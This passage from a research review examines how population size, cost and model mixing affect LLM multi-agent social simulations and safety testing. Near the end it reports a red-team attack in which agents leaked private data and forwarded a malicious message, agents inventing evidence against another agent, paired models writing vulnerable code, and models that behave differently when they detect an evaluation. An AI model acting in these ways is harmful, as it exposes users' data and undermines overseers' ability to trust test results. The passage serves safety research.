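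The other three comparisons are harder to interpret because several things changed at once. In the original herd experiment (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025), an agent answered a question after reading a list of other agents' answers. In the new version, the agent discussed the question with peers instructed to favour a particular answer, and had to work out what most of them thought. It may have given in less often because it no longer recognised the experiment, or because it was less sure that there was a majority. Agents in the conformity experiments of De Marzo and colleagues also read a list of opinions, so the majority force might be weaker if they had to infer those opinions from conversation.

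Cisneros-Velarde (2024), in *Large Language Models can Achieve Social Balance*, tested the theory of *social balance* on language-model agents. In a balanced group of three, a friend's friend is a friend and an enemy's enemy is a friend. A looser version of the theory also allows three mutual enemies. Cisneros-Velarde told each agent who liked whom and asked it to update its own view. With the same update rule, groups of three Llama 3 70B agents reached balance in 100% of runs when prompted for an "appraisal" of another agent, but in only 19% when prompted for an "opinion".

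Zhou and colleagues instead gave the agents personalities and let them talk. The agents then described one another in their own words, and software classified each description as positive or negative. Balance became much rarer, but classification errors could explain some of the drop. A group of three contains six views, because each agent has a view of the other two. If the software classified each view correctly 90% of the time, a balanced group would look balanced only about 53% of the time.

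In the network experiment, agents joined one at a time and chose whom to connect with. De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023), in *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models*, showed each newcomer a list of random names and how many connections each agent already had. A few agents ended up with far more connections than the rest. But the list made it easy for a model to recognise the well-known theory that newcomers prefer well-connected agents. In the new version, each newcomer talked to every existing agent, wrote a one-sentence impression of each and chose up to three. A few agents still ended up with far more connections than the rest, and in an early version of the audit, a power law fitted the new network better (an R² of 0.93) than the original (0.56).

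A network of 300 agents is a weak test of a power law because its distribution of connections has a much shorter tail than that of a network of 2,500. In the standard theory, if each newcomer makes three connections, the best-connected of N agents has roughly 3√N connections, which is about 50 for 300 agents and 150 for 2,500.

### What this means for claims about size

Zhou and colleagues did not test the effect of population size. They changed the number of agents in only one reproduction, the one on network growth, because having every newcomer talk to every existing agent would have required too many conversations with 2,500 agents. They also count runs that differ only in the number of agents as a single study. Their percentages therefore cannot show whether results from large groups are more or less reliable than those from small ones.

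They also left out a claim about group size made in one of the papers they chose. Cisneros-Velarde tested groups of six and ten as well as three. In the larger groups, two smaller models often reached balance more frequently than Llama 3 70B. He takes this as possible evidence that larger groups follow different dynamics.

Balance is a much stricter condition in a larger group, because every trio within it has to be balanced. A group of six contains 20 trios, and a group of ten contains 120. If a coin toss decided whether each pair were friends or enemies, half of all groups of three would be balanced in the strict sense, but only one in 1,024 groups of six would be. This could explain why Llama 3 70B did worse in larger groups, but not why the smaller models overtook it. However, the larger groups had only ten random starting patterns, compared with 640 runs in each setting for groups of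 three. Agents in larger groups also had more relationships to consider at each step. More runs would help establish whether the change in ranking is real.

A study can meet all six requirements and still not support a claim about population size. Only three papers met them all in the January version of the audit, including OASIS and Generative Agents. But both tests of size in OASIS changed other things along with the number of agents, and Generative Agents used only one population size.

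A flaw in the prompt can also become more serious as the group grows. If one sentence makes every agent slightly more likely to pick option A, and the agents vote independently, A will win almost every vote in a large group. A researcher who tested the prompt on three agents would probably not notice the bias, and might then think A kept winning in the large group because of how the agents interacted.

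### When the AI population is the subject

The audit targets simulations offered as evidence about human societies, where too little variety is a serious fault. A systematic review in *Position: LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* found that fewer than half of the studies explicitly assessed how much behaviour varied, and that most of those reported less variation than among people. If identical agents reach a consensus that a varied human crowd would not, the consensus is an artefact of the simulation. But if a company deploys 10,000 copies of one model, those copies may reach the same consensus in practice.

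Zhou and colleagues accept this distinction and write that their principles do not apply to studies of how groups of AI agents behave. But the 39 papers they used to develop the principles included the naming-game study by Flint Ashery and colleagues, which passed on interaction, memory and neutral prompts and failed on varied agents, recognition and human data. That study's agents are not meant to represent people, so the lack of variety and human data does not undermine its conclusions about AI populations.

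Some of the other requirements still matter for such studies. If the prompt tells agents to conform, their conformity is not evidence of a spontaneous group effect. But a tester should keep any instruction that the deployed agents will also have, because it is part of the system. A claim about a group also needs either a live group or a prediction checked against one. Flint and colleagues, for example, used single-agent measurements to simulate large populations, but compared some of the results with live runs.

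Simulated agents should match the deployed system in variety and memory. Identical agents without memory are the right choice if the deployed system is built that way, but not if it mixes models or keeps long records.

Agents may still behave differently if they notice that they are in a test. This is more of a concern with an artificial game than with a copy of the real task, because the copy's prompt is much like the one the agents would see in actual use.

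Human data is necessary only for claims that AI agents resemble people. For other claims, records of real AI populations are more useful. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy analysed 7 million posts and interactions by 32,000 agents over a year on Chirper.ai, a social media platform for AI agents. They found that the agents tended to form ties with similar agents and to influence one another. These findings describe that population whether or not people behave the same way, and human data is needed only for the further claim that its networks resemble human ones.

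Validation is often weak even when researchers want to learn about people. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, another systematic review, found that researchers often relied on how plausible the results looked, or on outcomes only loosely connected to the mechanisms the studies were meant to test.

### Why many copies can count as one or two agents

Asking more agents to estimate something helps only if their errors differ. Suppose each agent's error has variance v, and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The average of N estimates then has an error variance of v[1 + ρ(N − 1)]/N, compared with v/N if the errors were independent. The group is therefore only as accurate as a smaller number of independent agents,

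N_eff = N / [1 + ρ(N − 1)].

This equals N if ρ is 0. If ρ is above 0, it approaches 1/ρ as more copies are added but cannot exceed it.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured the correlation between errors in answers to Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. For two answers from the same model, the correlation was 0.906, so 30 copies were equivalent to about 1.10 independent estimators. By the same formula, a million copies would also be equivalent to about 1.10. The correlation between different models was lower, at 0.591, but 30 of them would still be equivalent to only about 1.65.

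Copies of a model share errors partly because they have the same training and partly because they often read the same source. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) separates these two causes. Let σ² be the variance of the source's error, ν² the variance of each agent's error in reading it, and γ the correlation between two agents' reading errors. The variance of the agents' combined estimate never falls below σ² + γν², however many agents contribute, and varying the prompts does not remove errors that every copy still makes.

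A similar limit applies to votes. In a simple model from *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), all the agents give the same answer with probability ρ, and otherwise they answer independently. If each of 1,001 agents is right 55% of the time and ρ is 0.9, the majority is right only about 59% of the time, compared with 99.9% for independent agents. This is because 90% of the time the agents all give the same answer, which is no more likely to be right than a single agent's.

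Agents can fail together for reasons other than being copies of the same model. In *Hanabi*, a cooperative card game, *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that three copies of a model were all wrong far more often than independent errors would predict, but most of the excess came from situations that were hard for every agent. Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. The study of Fermi questions found no clear difference between models of the same family and others, so choosing models from different developers may not always help.

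Conversation can make agents even less independent. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three agents answered questions and then either debated or reflected separately for twelve rounds. They counted as 1.70 to 2.10 independent voters after reflecting alone but only 1.02 to 1.07 after debating, so agreement after debate provided almost no more evidence than one agent's answer.

These figures concern how much information a group provides, and 1,000 copies can still behave differently from one agent in some simulations. In the naming game, luck averages out among many copies, but their shared bias remains. Among varied agents, some might lean towards one word and some towards the other, leaving a weaker overall bias.

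The naming game's outcome is therefore probably more predictable in large groups of identical agents than in large mixed groups. A simulation with identical agents may exaggerate how predictable a human crowd would be, although a deployment of identical agents would really be that predictable. A researcher could test this by running mixed groups of several sizes and comparing the results with those from each model alone.

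## What large simulations cost and how the cost is cut

To test whether group size matters, researchers have to run groups of several sizes, many times each. This soon becomes expensive with live language models, and the cost explains many of the gaps in the evidence. Some methods make large simulations much cheaper, but each leaves out something that might affect the result.

### The price of a direct run

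In the naming game, a population round has as many interactions as there are agents, and each interaction takes two model calls, one for each agent. A 30-round run with 10,000 agents takes 600,000 calls. Flint and colleagues typically ran each combination of model and word pair 1,000 times at each population size. With live calls, one combination at 10,000 agents would have taken 600 million calls.

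AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (*A Parallelized Framework for Simulating Large-Scale LLM Agents with Realistic Environments*, 2025) tested the software behind AgentSociety and measured an average of 348 input tokens and 62 output tokens per call. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for AI agents, lists prices from early 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2 cost $0.28 per million input tokens and $0.42 per million output tokens, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash cost $0.50 and $3.00.

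| Simulation | Model calls | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 agents, one run | 1,440 | $0.18 | $0.52 |
| 10,000 agents, one run | 600,000 | $74 | $216 |
| 10,000 agents, 1,000 runs | 600 million | $74,000 | $216,000 |
| A million agents, one run | 60 million | $7,400 | $21,600 |
| Stored responses, any number of agents and runs | 1,365 | $0.17 | $0.49 |

Naming-game prompts contain the rules and up to five past interactions, so they are probably longer than 348 tokens, which would make the true cost higher. The price per token is realistic, though. The DeepSeek prices work out at $0.30 per million tokens, and *SimCity* (2025), a simulation of a city's economy, reports about 800,000 tokens and $0.25 per step, or $0.31 per million tokens.

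Both of these models are cheap. With a leading model at ten times the price of Gemini 3 Flash, one run with 10,000 agents would cost about $2,200, and 1,000 runs would cost about $2.2 million. Models that reason before they answer also cost more to run because they generate more tokens. An extra 1,000 tokens of reasoning per call would make the Gemini 3 Flash bill about nine times as large.

Flint and colleagues avoided nearly all of this by recording the model's response to each of the 1,365 possible memories, which takes slightly fewer calls than one live run with 24 agents. Covering both orders of the two words doubles the number of calls to 2,730. For all 44 combinations of model and word pair, stored responses would cost about $15 at the DeepSeek prices, while 1,000 live runs of each combination, with 10,000 agents per run, would cost $3.3 million.

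The method works only because these agents have few possible memories. In Flint Ashery and colleagues' original experiments, agents usually chose among ten names. One remembered interaction could take 100 forms, so an agent with room for five could have about 10 billion different memories. Running the simulation live would take far less computation than building a table of that size.

### When every agent reads all the others

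In the majority-following game of De Marzo and colleagues, each agent reads the opinions of all the others before it chooses. With N agents, a round has N updates and each prompt lists N − 1 opinions, so the model reads N(N − 1) opinions per round. The total is 2,450 for 50 agents and 999,000 for 1,000 agents, about 400 times as many.

If each line of the list takes six tokens, a ten-round run with 1,000 agents uses about 60 million input tokens. This costs $17 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and $600 with a model that charges $10 per million tokens. A million agents would be impractical even at the DeepSeek price, because each prompt would be six million tokens long and a single round would cost about $1.7 million.

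A prompt that gave only the number of supporters on each side would stay the same length at any group size. But when Itkin added these numbers to the list, GPT-4o's majority force stopped declining as groups grew. The shorter prompt might therefore remove the effect of group size that the researcher wanted to measure.

### What researchers left out

De Marzo and colleagues measured how long groups took to agree, using five runs at most sizes. For GPT-4 Turbo, they did only three runs with 500 agents and one with 1,000, and one run cannot show how much the time varies. They left Claude 3 Opus out of the analysis of group size because it cost too much. It was one of only two models whose agents agreed in every run with 50 agents, but the study does not show whether it could also reach agreement in unusually large groups.

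Flint and colleagues mostly studied agents that exchange single words. They also tried a version in which agents gave short reasons, but it cost substantially more, allowed fewer population sizes and runs, and was harder to connect to their equations. As a result, the most detailed evidence on population size comes from agents that communicate very little.

Cost may also explain why the five simulated towns that the company Emergence AI presented in May 2026, to wide press coverage, had only ten agents each. *Emergence World* describes towns that run continuously, where each agent has three kinds of memory and more than 120 tools. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth mixed all four. According to Pajiba, the models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, so at least three of the four were lighter models rather than their developers' best.

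Fortune (2026) reports that the Claude town remained a largely stable democracy without crime for the planned 15 days, while the Grok town recorded 183 crimes and died out within four days. A contrast this large probably reflects a real difference between the models, but each town was run only once. If both kinds of town collapsed half the time, Grok's would collapse and Claude's would survive in a quarter of such paired runs.

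Agents with detailed memories use many tokens even in much simpler towns. *Affordable Generative Agents* (2024) reports that the 25-agent town of Smallville used 25.4 million tokens, or about a million per agent. By the estimate above, an agent in a 30-round naming game uses about 25,000, so the same total would run a naming game with about 1,000 agents. A modified version of the town used 10.9 million tokens. The percentage saved was larger in a town of three agents, because the modified version left the agents' reactions to events and to one another unchanged.

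Agents' reactions can also make token use uneven. *Hierarchical Generative Agents for Simulating Sequential Human Behavior* (2026) found that token use in a simulated fire rose steeply as the number of agents increased from one to five. With three or more agents, token use jumped at certain steps, probably because several agents had to make new plans at the same time.

### Calling the model less often

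Yang and colleagues could run a million agents in OASIS partly because few of them acted at any one time. The ordinary agents each had a 1% chance of acting in each of 60 steps, so they took about 600,000 actions in total, compared with 60 million if all had acted at every step. By this count, the million-agent run involved no more decisions than one naming game with 10,000 agents.

The run still took up to a week on 24 A100 GPUs, processors used to run language models. Zhang and colleagues completed about 119 calls per second on 24 similar GPUs. At that rate, 600,000 calls would take less than an hour and a half. Much of the week was probably spent processing longer prompts, generating a written reason for each action and recommending posts.

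Leaving most agents inactive can make a simulation more realistic. When Yang and colleagues recreated 28 real Twitter cascades, the results matched reality better if agents followed the real users' active hours than if every agent was always active. In the million-agent run, however, every ordinary agent had the same low chance of acting. Agents averaged 0.6 actions each, so few could respond to something and then act again. Effects that depend on repeated contact, such as the conventions in the naming game, could hardly have developed.

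Another approach is to use the language model only for selected users and a simpler rule for the rest. *Integrating LLM and Diffusion-Based Agents for Social Simulation* (2025) compares the token use of several systems on messages from the Chinese network Weibo. Its own system, TriSim, takes this approach and needed 0.50 million tokens per message. Two full simulations, AgentSociety and YuLan-OneSim, needed 8.9 million and 64.4 million. The weakness of this approach is that only the selected users can behave in ways the simpler rule does not cover.

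Similar agents can also share one model call. Yang and colleagues note that AgentTorch reached 8.4 million agents by using the model for typical members of a group, such as people of a certain age and gender. This hides differences within each group, and it can also distort the effect of population size. If 8.4 million agents belong to 100 groups, and everyone in a group copies one randomly drawn answer, chance affects the result as much as it would among 100 agents. If the call instead returns a probability and every agent draws its own answer, chance averages out over all 8.4 million agents.

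Giving agents fewer contacts might also save money. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He et al., 2025) tested how the network affects opinions among 1,000 agents, using live model calls. About 20 agents spoke on each of 20 simulated days, and each of their contacts needed one call to update its opinion. That comes to roughly 2,400 calls with an average of six contacts per agent and about 21,600 with 54, not counting the agents' daily reflections.

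Opinions hardly moved in the sparse networks, while in the dense ones they drew closer together and became more sceptical. But agents in the dense networks, who had 54 contacts, also heard about nine times as many messages, which may explain the difference. Running the sparse networks nine times as long would separate the effect of density from that of the number of messages, though it would also eliminate the saving.

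### Smaller models and imitations of models

Small models let researchers run large populations on their own hardware. Zhang and colleagues ran 30,000 AgentSociety agents on Qwen2.5-7B, a model small enough for a single GPU. With 24 GPUs, five minutes of simulated time took about four minutes. A full simulated day would take about 20 hours and 8.6 million calls, which would cost about $1,100 at the DeepSeek prices. In their tests, speed grew in proportion to the number of GPUs. If that continued, a million agents would need about 700 GPUs to keep pace with real time.

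The 30,000 agents sent one another only about 71 messages in each five-minute round, so a group effect that depends on conversation would have had little chance to appear.

A small model may also behave differently from the one it replaces, as when Phi-4 and GPT-4o populations settled on different words in the naming game. Guan and colleagues found a milder difference when agents decided how much money to entrust to a stranger. The average amount differed between Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1-nano, but with both models, agents with more education or a higher social class sent more. A cheap model may therefore reproduce the direction of an effect but not its size.

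Guan and colleagues' main experiment simulated how opinions spread among a billion agents. Calling a language model for each decision was infeasible at this scale, so for each topic they collected about 400,000 responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash and trained a small neural network to imitate them. The network takes the demographic profiles and opinions of a speaker and a listener, and predicts whether the listener will end up agreeing, disagreeing or neutral.

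The billion agents shared 10,000 profiles, so about 100,000 agents had each one. With three possible opinions on each side, there are

10,000 × 10,000 × 3 × 3 = 900 million

possible encounters. The researchers stored the network's answer to every one, and the simulation then only had to look the answers up. At the prices used above, 400,000 calls cost between $50 and $150. In the simulation, two million influential agents passed on their opinions in each of 100 rounds. Even with one listener each, live calls would have cost between $25,000 and $72,000.

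The substitutes imitated Gemini only approximately. Guan and colleagues trained five kinds on the claim that AI automation will cause mass unemployment, and measured how often listeners changed their opinion. The rate differed from Gemini's by 8.6 percentage points for the best substitute and 19.4 for the worst. On another topic, picking a different version of the same network cut the gap from 7.1 points to 2.5, with almost no loss in the accuracy of individual predictions.

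The stored answers also remove chance from each encounter. If Gemini would change a certain listener's mind 45% of the time, a simulation that uses only the most likely answer will never change it.

To check the method, Guan and colleagues used the substitute for none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the live calls in a network of 10,000 agents. Opinions followed similar curves each time, which is good evidence that the substitute reproduces the overall trend at that size.

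They also point out that five runs with a billion agents differed by less than 0.01%. Such close agreement is expected when averaging over a billion agents. It doesn't show that the results are accurate, since any error in the table recurs in every run.

Equations can replace the simulation of individual agents. The mean-field equation for the naming game tracks the share of agents holding each of 1,365 possible memories, and solving it takes the same amount of computation for a thousand agents as for a billion. But the equation leaves out chance, so it cannot show how often a group of ten settles on the weak word or how long a trapped group takes to escape.

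### Size, repeats, length and detail

The size of the population, the number of runs, their length and the detail of each agent all compete for the same money. The total cost is roughly

N × rounds × runs × calls per agent per round × price per call,

so doubling any one of these means halving another. The next table shows what $1,000 buys in the naming game, at the Gemini 3 Flash prices and with 30 rounds per run. Its last column gives the chance of seeing, at least once, an outcome that occurs in 1% of runs.

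| Agents in each run | Runs for $1,000 | Chance of seeing the 1% outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1,929 | Nearly 100% |
| 100 | 462 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 46 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 4% |

If an outcome occurs in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in R runs is 1 − 0.99ᴿ. A 95% chance requires 299 runs, and a 99% chance requires 459. With 10,000 agents, 299 runs would cost about $65,000. Showing that population size changes the risk requires even more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, a researcher would need about 2,300 runs at each size.

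Repeating a small simulation can also be a better use of time than running a large one. In the OASIS test of herding on false statements, each step took 20 seconds with 100 agents and 15 minutes with 10,000, on the same four GPUs. Yang and colleagues could have run the small simulation 45 times in the time the large one took, which would have made weak herding easier to detect.

When agents do not influence one another, many small runs are as good as one large one. Guan and colleagues report that the gap between younger and older agents in the game of entrusting money to a stranger became more pronounced in larger populations. But each agent chose an amount before hearing from any other, so population size could not have affected its choice. The larger populations gave a more precise estimate of the gap, as a larger survey would. *GenSim* (2024), a paper on another simulation platform, similarly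 reports that predicted product ratings varied widely between repeats when the sample was small. Pooling the repeats would have reduced this variation without a larger population.

Slow changes can only be observed in long runs. By the earlier estimate, 200 agents with a majority force of 2 and a bias of 0.2 would stay trapped on their disfavoured opinion for around 50,000 rounds. Observing one such escape would take about 10 million calls and cost at least $3,600 with Gemini 3 Flash. Emergence AI has prioritised long runs over large populations. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that the company follows its agents for weeks or months, while the usual tests last hours or days.

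A very small budget requires reducing the number of agents, the size of the model and the simulated time together. In the original Agentopia simulation, 100 agents lived together for ten simulated years, using a model with 397 billion parameters. *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (2026) describes a version that runs on a single consumer graphics card, with five agents in one apartment, a model with 8 billion parameters and three runs of up to a year. Added up across all agents, these runs cover about 15 years of simulated life, compared with 1,000 in the original. In the smaller version, about 10% of the activity records contained no response from the model, and one run stopped before the end of the year because the agents' accumulated text no longer fitted into the prompt.

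## When a small test predicts a large population

Large runs are expensive, so most testers would rather run a small population and use it to predict what a large one will do. Whether this works depends on how and why the behaviour changes with the number of agents.

### Four ways an effect can depend on size

The table compares the main cases in which researchers ran different numbers of agents or drew conclusions about large groups.

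| What the researchers measured | Number of agents | Did only N change? | What happened as N grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flint and colleagues: winning word in the naming game | 2 to 1,000,000 | Yes | The favoured word won more often, and eventually every time |
| Passaro and colleagues: "he" or "she" among GPT-4o agents with four fixed neighbours | 1,000 to 100,000 | Yes | "He" went from 71% of runs to 100% |
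| Flint and colleagues: Llama agents' reversal from "straight" to "gay" | From 2 upwards | Yes | Appeared at six agents |
| Flint and colleagues: Llama agents' agreement on "old" or "young" | From 2 upwards | Yes | Disappeared in large populations |
| De Marzo and colleagues: unanimity on one of two letters | 10 to 1,000 | No, the prompt also grew | Disappeared above about 30, 80 or 1,000 agents, depending on the model |
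| *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*: one agent's tendency to follow the majority | Lists for groups of 20 to 500 | No, the prompt also grew | Stayed level or rose slightly |
| Centola and colleagues: committed share that overturns a convention, in a model of human players | 20 to 100,000 | Yes | Barely changed |
| OASIS: disagreement with false posts that started with a dislike | 100 to 10,000 | No, the number of posts also grew | Became visible by 10,000 |
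| Dochkina: share of unique roles | 4 to 64 | Unclear, the models may differ | Rose from 75% to 91% |
| Zhou and colleagues: inequality in a growing network | 300, against 2,500 in the original | No, the agents also talked first | A few agents still had far more connections than the rest |
| Project Sid: jobs, taxes and religion in Minecraft | 29 to 500 | No, each experiment had one size | No comparison possible |

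In five of these eleven cases, only the population size changed. One of the five is a model of human players, and the other four come from the naming game with stored responses. The evidence that size alone matters is therefore strong, but it covers few settings.

Some effects become more certain as the population grows. In the naming game, a small group may settle on the favoured word only slightly more often than on its rival, but a large group always settles on the favoured word. A small test then shows the correct direction of the bias but understates its effect in a large population.

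Other effects appear only above a certain population size, so a small test can miss them, as it would miss the Llama agents' reversal. The herding in OASIS also seemed to need thousands of agents, although the extra data in the larger run could explain that.

Agreement can also disappear above a certain population size, as it does when Llama agents choose between "old" and "young" or when older models try to reach unanimity. In these cases, a small test overstates how well a larger population will coordinate.

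Finally, some effects depend on proportions of the population, not on its size N. If a convention collapses when a quarter of the group opposes it, a small test gives roughly the right percentage, with some random error. For language-model agents this is mostly a prediction, because the conformity study tested its tipping formula only with 50 ordinary agents.

The thresholds may be less sudden than they sound. Flint and colleagues found that the chance of settling on the eventual winner rises with N for every model and word pair, so the reversal at six agents is probably just the point where that chance passes 50%. Plotting the percentages for two, three, four and five agents might show "gay" winning more often as the group grows, which a tester who recorded only the more frequent winner would miss.

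Shares and averages are safer to extrapolate than all-or-nothing outcomes such as unanimity. With a constant majority force, average agreement is about the same at every population size, but unanimity becomes harder to reach as the number of dissenters grows with N.

### Three views on how to test

Flint and colleagues want testers to try many population sizes. Andrea Baronchelli, the senior researcher, told Quadir that testers "have to sweep the range" because groups of different sizes can behave in qualitatively different ways. He compared testing one agent to studying a traffic jam by looking at one car. He thinks the size at which behaviour changes depends on the model and on what the agents are deciding.

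Flint and colleagues add that some risks may arise only at particular sizes, "whether intermediate or large". For example, a group could get stuck on an opinion its members disfavour only at intermediate sizes. In a small group, chance soon moves the agents off that opinion, and in a large group of older models, the majority force may be too weak to keep them on it. Only groups in between would stay stuck, so a tester who compared ten agents with a thousand would miss the problem.

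A sweep of population sizes has the advantage of needing no theory, but its results cannot rule out a change in behaviour just beyond the largest population tested.

The alternative is to measure how single agents respond and calculate how the population will behave. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* states that a population's tipping point can be calculated from measurable features of its agents, and that aligning individual agents does not guarantee collective safety. These claims are compatible because they concern different measurements. A standard safety test records an agent's view when it is alone, while the calculation needs the agent's answers when 10%, 50% or 90% of the others disagree with it.

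Calculation has worked well where the agents are simple. It predicted which conformity groups would stay trapped and which words would win in large naming games. De Marzo and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo groups of up to 1,000 agents, and the time the groups took to agree closely followed the magnet model with β set to 3.75, though there was only one run at the largest size.

Sometimes simple arithmetic is enough to predict a large population from a small test. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. The share of factual questions that a model could answer from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. If each rewrite reduced the share by the same proportion, the loss was about 6% each time. A chain of two agents would still score about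 85%, which looks harmless, but a tester could use that result to estimate the score for eight or twenty agents.

A more sceptical view is that we can learn little about deployment from simulations of any size, because they leave out the tools, networks and mixture of models that real agents have. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) comes close to this position, concluding that work on the risks of agent networks should start with real deployments. The researchers tested a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, which ran on several OpenAI models and had different instructions and memories. The agents had accumulated weeks of conversation and could send messages, trade and schedule meetings for the people they represented.

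In one attack, a malicious message passed through all six agents in a test group, and each disclosed private data before forwarding the message. This attack depended on tools that naming games don't include. In another attack, a false accusation against one agent drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented supporting evidence.

Mixing models can change the results even in a group of two. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Jones and others in which a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker one with few safeguards each produced vulnerable code less than 3% of the time. When the researchers split the task between them, the pair did so 43% of the time. Tests using only copies of one model would not have revealed this, however many copies they included.

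Agents also may not behave normally in a test. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

These are good reasons to distrust a forecast taken straight from a game to a deployment, but they don't show that simulations are uninformative. In the naming game, for example, Passaro and colleagues found that the network rarely changed which word won most runs. Realistic tests also have the same problem with size as other tests. Microsoft's researchers tested one platform, so we can't tell from their results how a network of 10,000 agents would differ from theirs.

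### When calculation can replace large runs

A calculation from single-agent responses is reliable if those responses stay the same as the population grows, the agents mix well, they have few relevant states, and they are similar to one another. Of the cases above, only the fully mixed naming game clearly meets all four conditions. When a condition fails, though, there is often a remedy that takes less computation than a large run.

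The naming game is designed so that an agent's responses don't depend on population size. In the majority-following game, older models respond differently as the group grows, so a calculation based on GPT-4o's responses in groups of 50 would wrongly predict agreement among 500. The tester can correct this by showing one agent a list as long as the large population would produce. For 10,000 agents, collecting 100 answers at each of 21 splits takes 2,100 model calls, while a single ten-round run of the full population takes 100,000.

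Agents with fixed neighbours are not well mixed, so a different option can win, as with GPT-4o and "he" or "she". The mean-field equation then no longer applies, but the tester can still simulate the network from stored responses, as Passaro and colleagues did. The tester needs to know which agents will interact with each other, and this may be hard to predict for a system that does not exist yet.

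The more states an agent can be in, the more a tester has to measure. A naming-game agent with two words has 1,365 possible memories. The conformity agents are simpler still, because two numbers, the majority force β and the bias h, describe each combination of model and opinion pair. Rescaling by these numbers puts nearly all the responses of nine models to 100 opinion pairs on the same curve. Agents in Minecraft, Smallville or Microsoft's platform remember free text, so nobody could list all their possible states.

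Small naming-game groups agree so quickly that their agents rarely build up the mixed records that help decide which word wins in large groups. Measuring only the states that agents reach in a small live run would therefore miss some of the states that matter most.

Similar agents make the calculation simpler, but different models are not an insuperable problem if the tester knows the proportions. In the majority-following game, suppose a fraction f of agents has majority force β₁ and the rest have β₂, with no bias. The average opinion then changes at the rate

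dm/dt = f·tanh(β₁m) + (1 − f)·tanh(β₂m) − m.

When m is small, this is close to [fβ₁ + (1 − f)β₂ − 1]m, so a majority forms if the average β is above 1. With equal numbers of agents at β = 3 and β = 0.5, the average is 1.75 and the group settles with about 82% on one side. A group with only β = 3 agents would be almost unanimous, and a group with only β = 0.5 agents would form no lasting majority. An experiment with two real models could easily test this prediction.

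But mixing models may not cancel their biases. The conformity researchers compared the nine models' biases across opinion pairs and found mostly positive correlations, especially within a family of models, so a mixed population might lean the same way as a uniform one on many political questions. The naming game gives less reason to expect this, because populations of different models sometimes settled on opposite words.

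Even when all four conditions hold, the measurements have to be precise. Suppose agents vote independently and each picks option A with probability 50.5%. Among 100,001 agents, A wins about 99.9% of the time. But if a tester asks one agent 1,000 times, the estimate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, and the tester would name the wrong favourite more than a third of the time. When the bias is very slight, predicting a large population can take about as many answers as the population has agents. Flint and colleagues avoided this sampling error by reading the probabilities directly from the models' scores, which works only if the developer makes them available.

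### A practical procedure

A tester who is unsure whether a calculation will hold can also run a sweep over population size, N. The tester should keep everything else the same, including the instructions, the mix of models, the number of contacts per agent and the number of population rounds. If deployed agents would see the whole group, the prompt has to grow with N, so the tester should separately measure how one agent responds to longer prompts.

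It makes sense to space the population sizes by ratio, for example 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300, and to do the most runs at the small sizes, where chance matters most and each run takes less compute. Some populations should start without a convention and others with one already in place. Only runs that start with a convention would reveal a stable one that large populations never reach from scratch, such as "White" among GPT-4o agents.

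The next step is to plot the outcome against N. Percentages flatten out near 100, so it helps to convert them into standard deviations on a normal curve. "African" won 59.9% of runs with three agents, 72.0% with ten and 98.1% with 100, or 0.25, 0.58 and 2.07 standard deviations. If the effect of chance shrinks with the square root of N, as in independent voting, the value at 100 agents should be about 3.2 times the value at ten. It is 3.6 times, which is close. Extrapolating from 100 agents at the square-root rate gives about 6.6 standard deviations at 1,000, or less than one win for "White" in a billion runs. In the simulations with 1,000 agents, "African" won 100% of runs, to three significant figures.

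A smooth curve doesn't rule out a threshold, so the tester should also compare the results with a theory of why the effect occurs. In the majority-following game, agents soon become unanimous only if β stays above ½ ln N. Recording only whether groups of 50 GPT-4o agents agree would not reveal that they are approaching this limit, but a plot of β against ½ ln N would show the difference shrinking before agreement fails. The extra runs should then use group sizes on either side of the predicted threshold. If the prediction is 80 agents, runs with 40 and 160 are more useful than one with 1,000.

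Finally, the tester should write down a prediction for one large run before starting it, because the prediction determines how much that run can prove. If the prediction is that "African" will practically always win, one win for "White" refutes it. But if "African" is predicted to win 70% of the time, either result fits, so the final winner provides very little evidence about whether the prediction is right.

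In that case, the course of the run is more informative. Among 10,000 agents choosing independently, the share using a word typically differs by only about half a percentage point from what their probabilities imply. A tester can therefore compare each round's share with the equation's prediction, and a steady gap would reveal an error long before the run ended. The tester could then repeat the single-agent measurements with prompts from the large run to see whether the responses had changed or the calculation had left out something about the contacts.

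### What safety bodies and laboratories do

Advice to test agents together is now common. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, security tests of leading models covered only individual systems. They called for tests of manipulation and collusion between agents, open-ended simulations, and studies of how well these tests and simulations match real deployments.

They also expect that simulating many of the most advanced agents will cost too much, and suggest training smaller models to stand in for them in a restricted setting. A stand-in would have to match how the larger model responds to other agents, because the naming game shows that matching the answers it gives when alone would not be enough.

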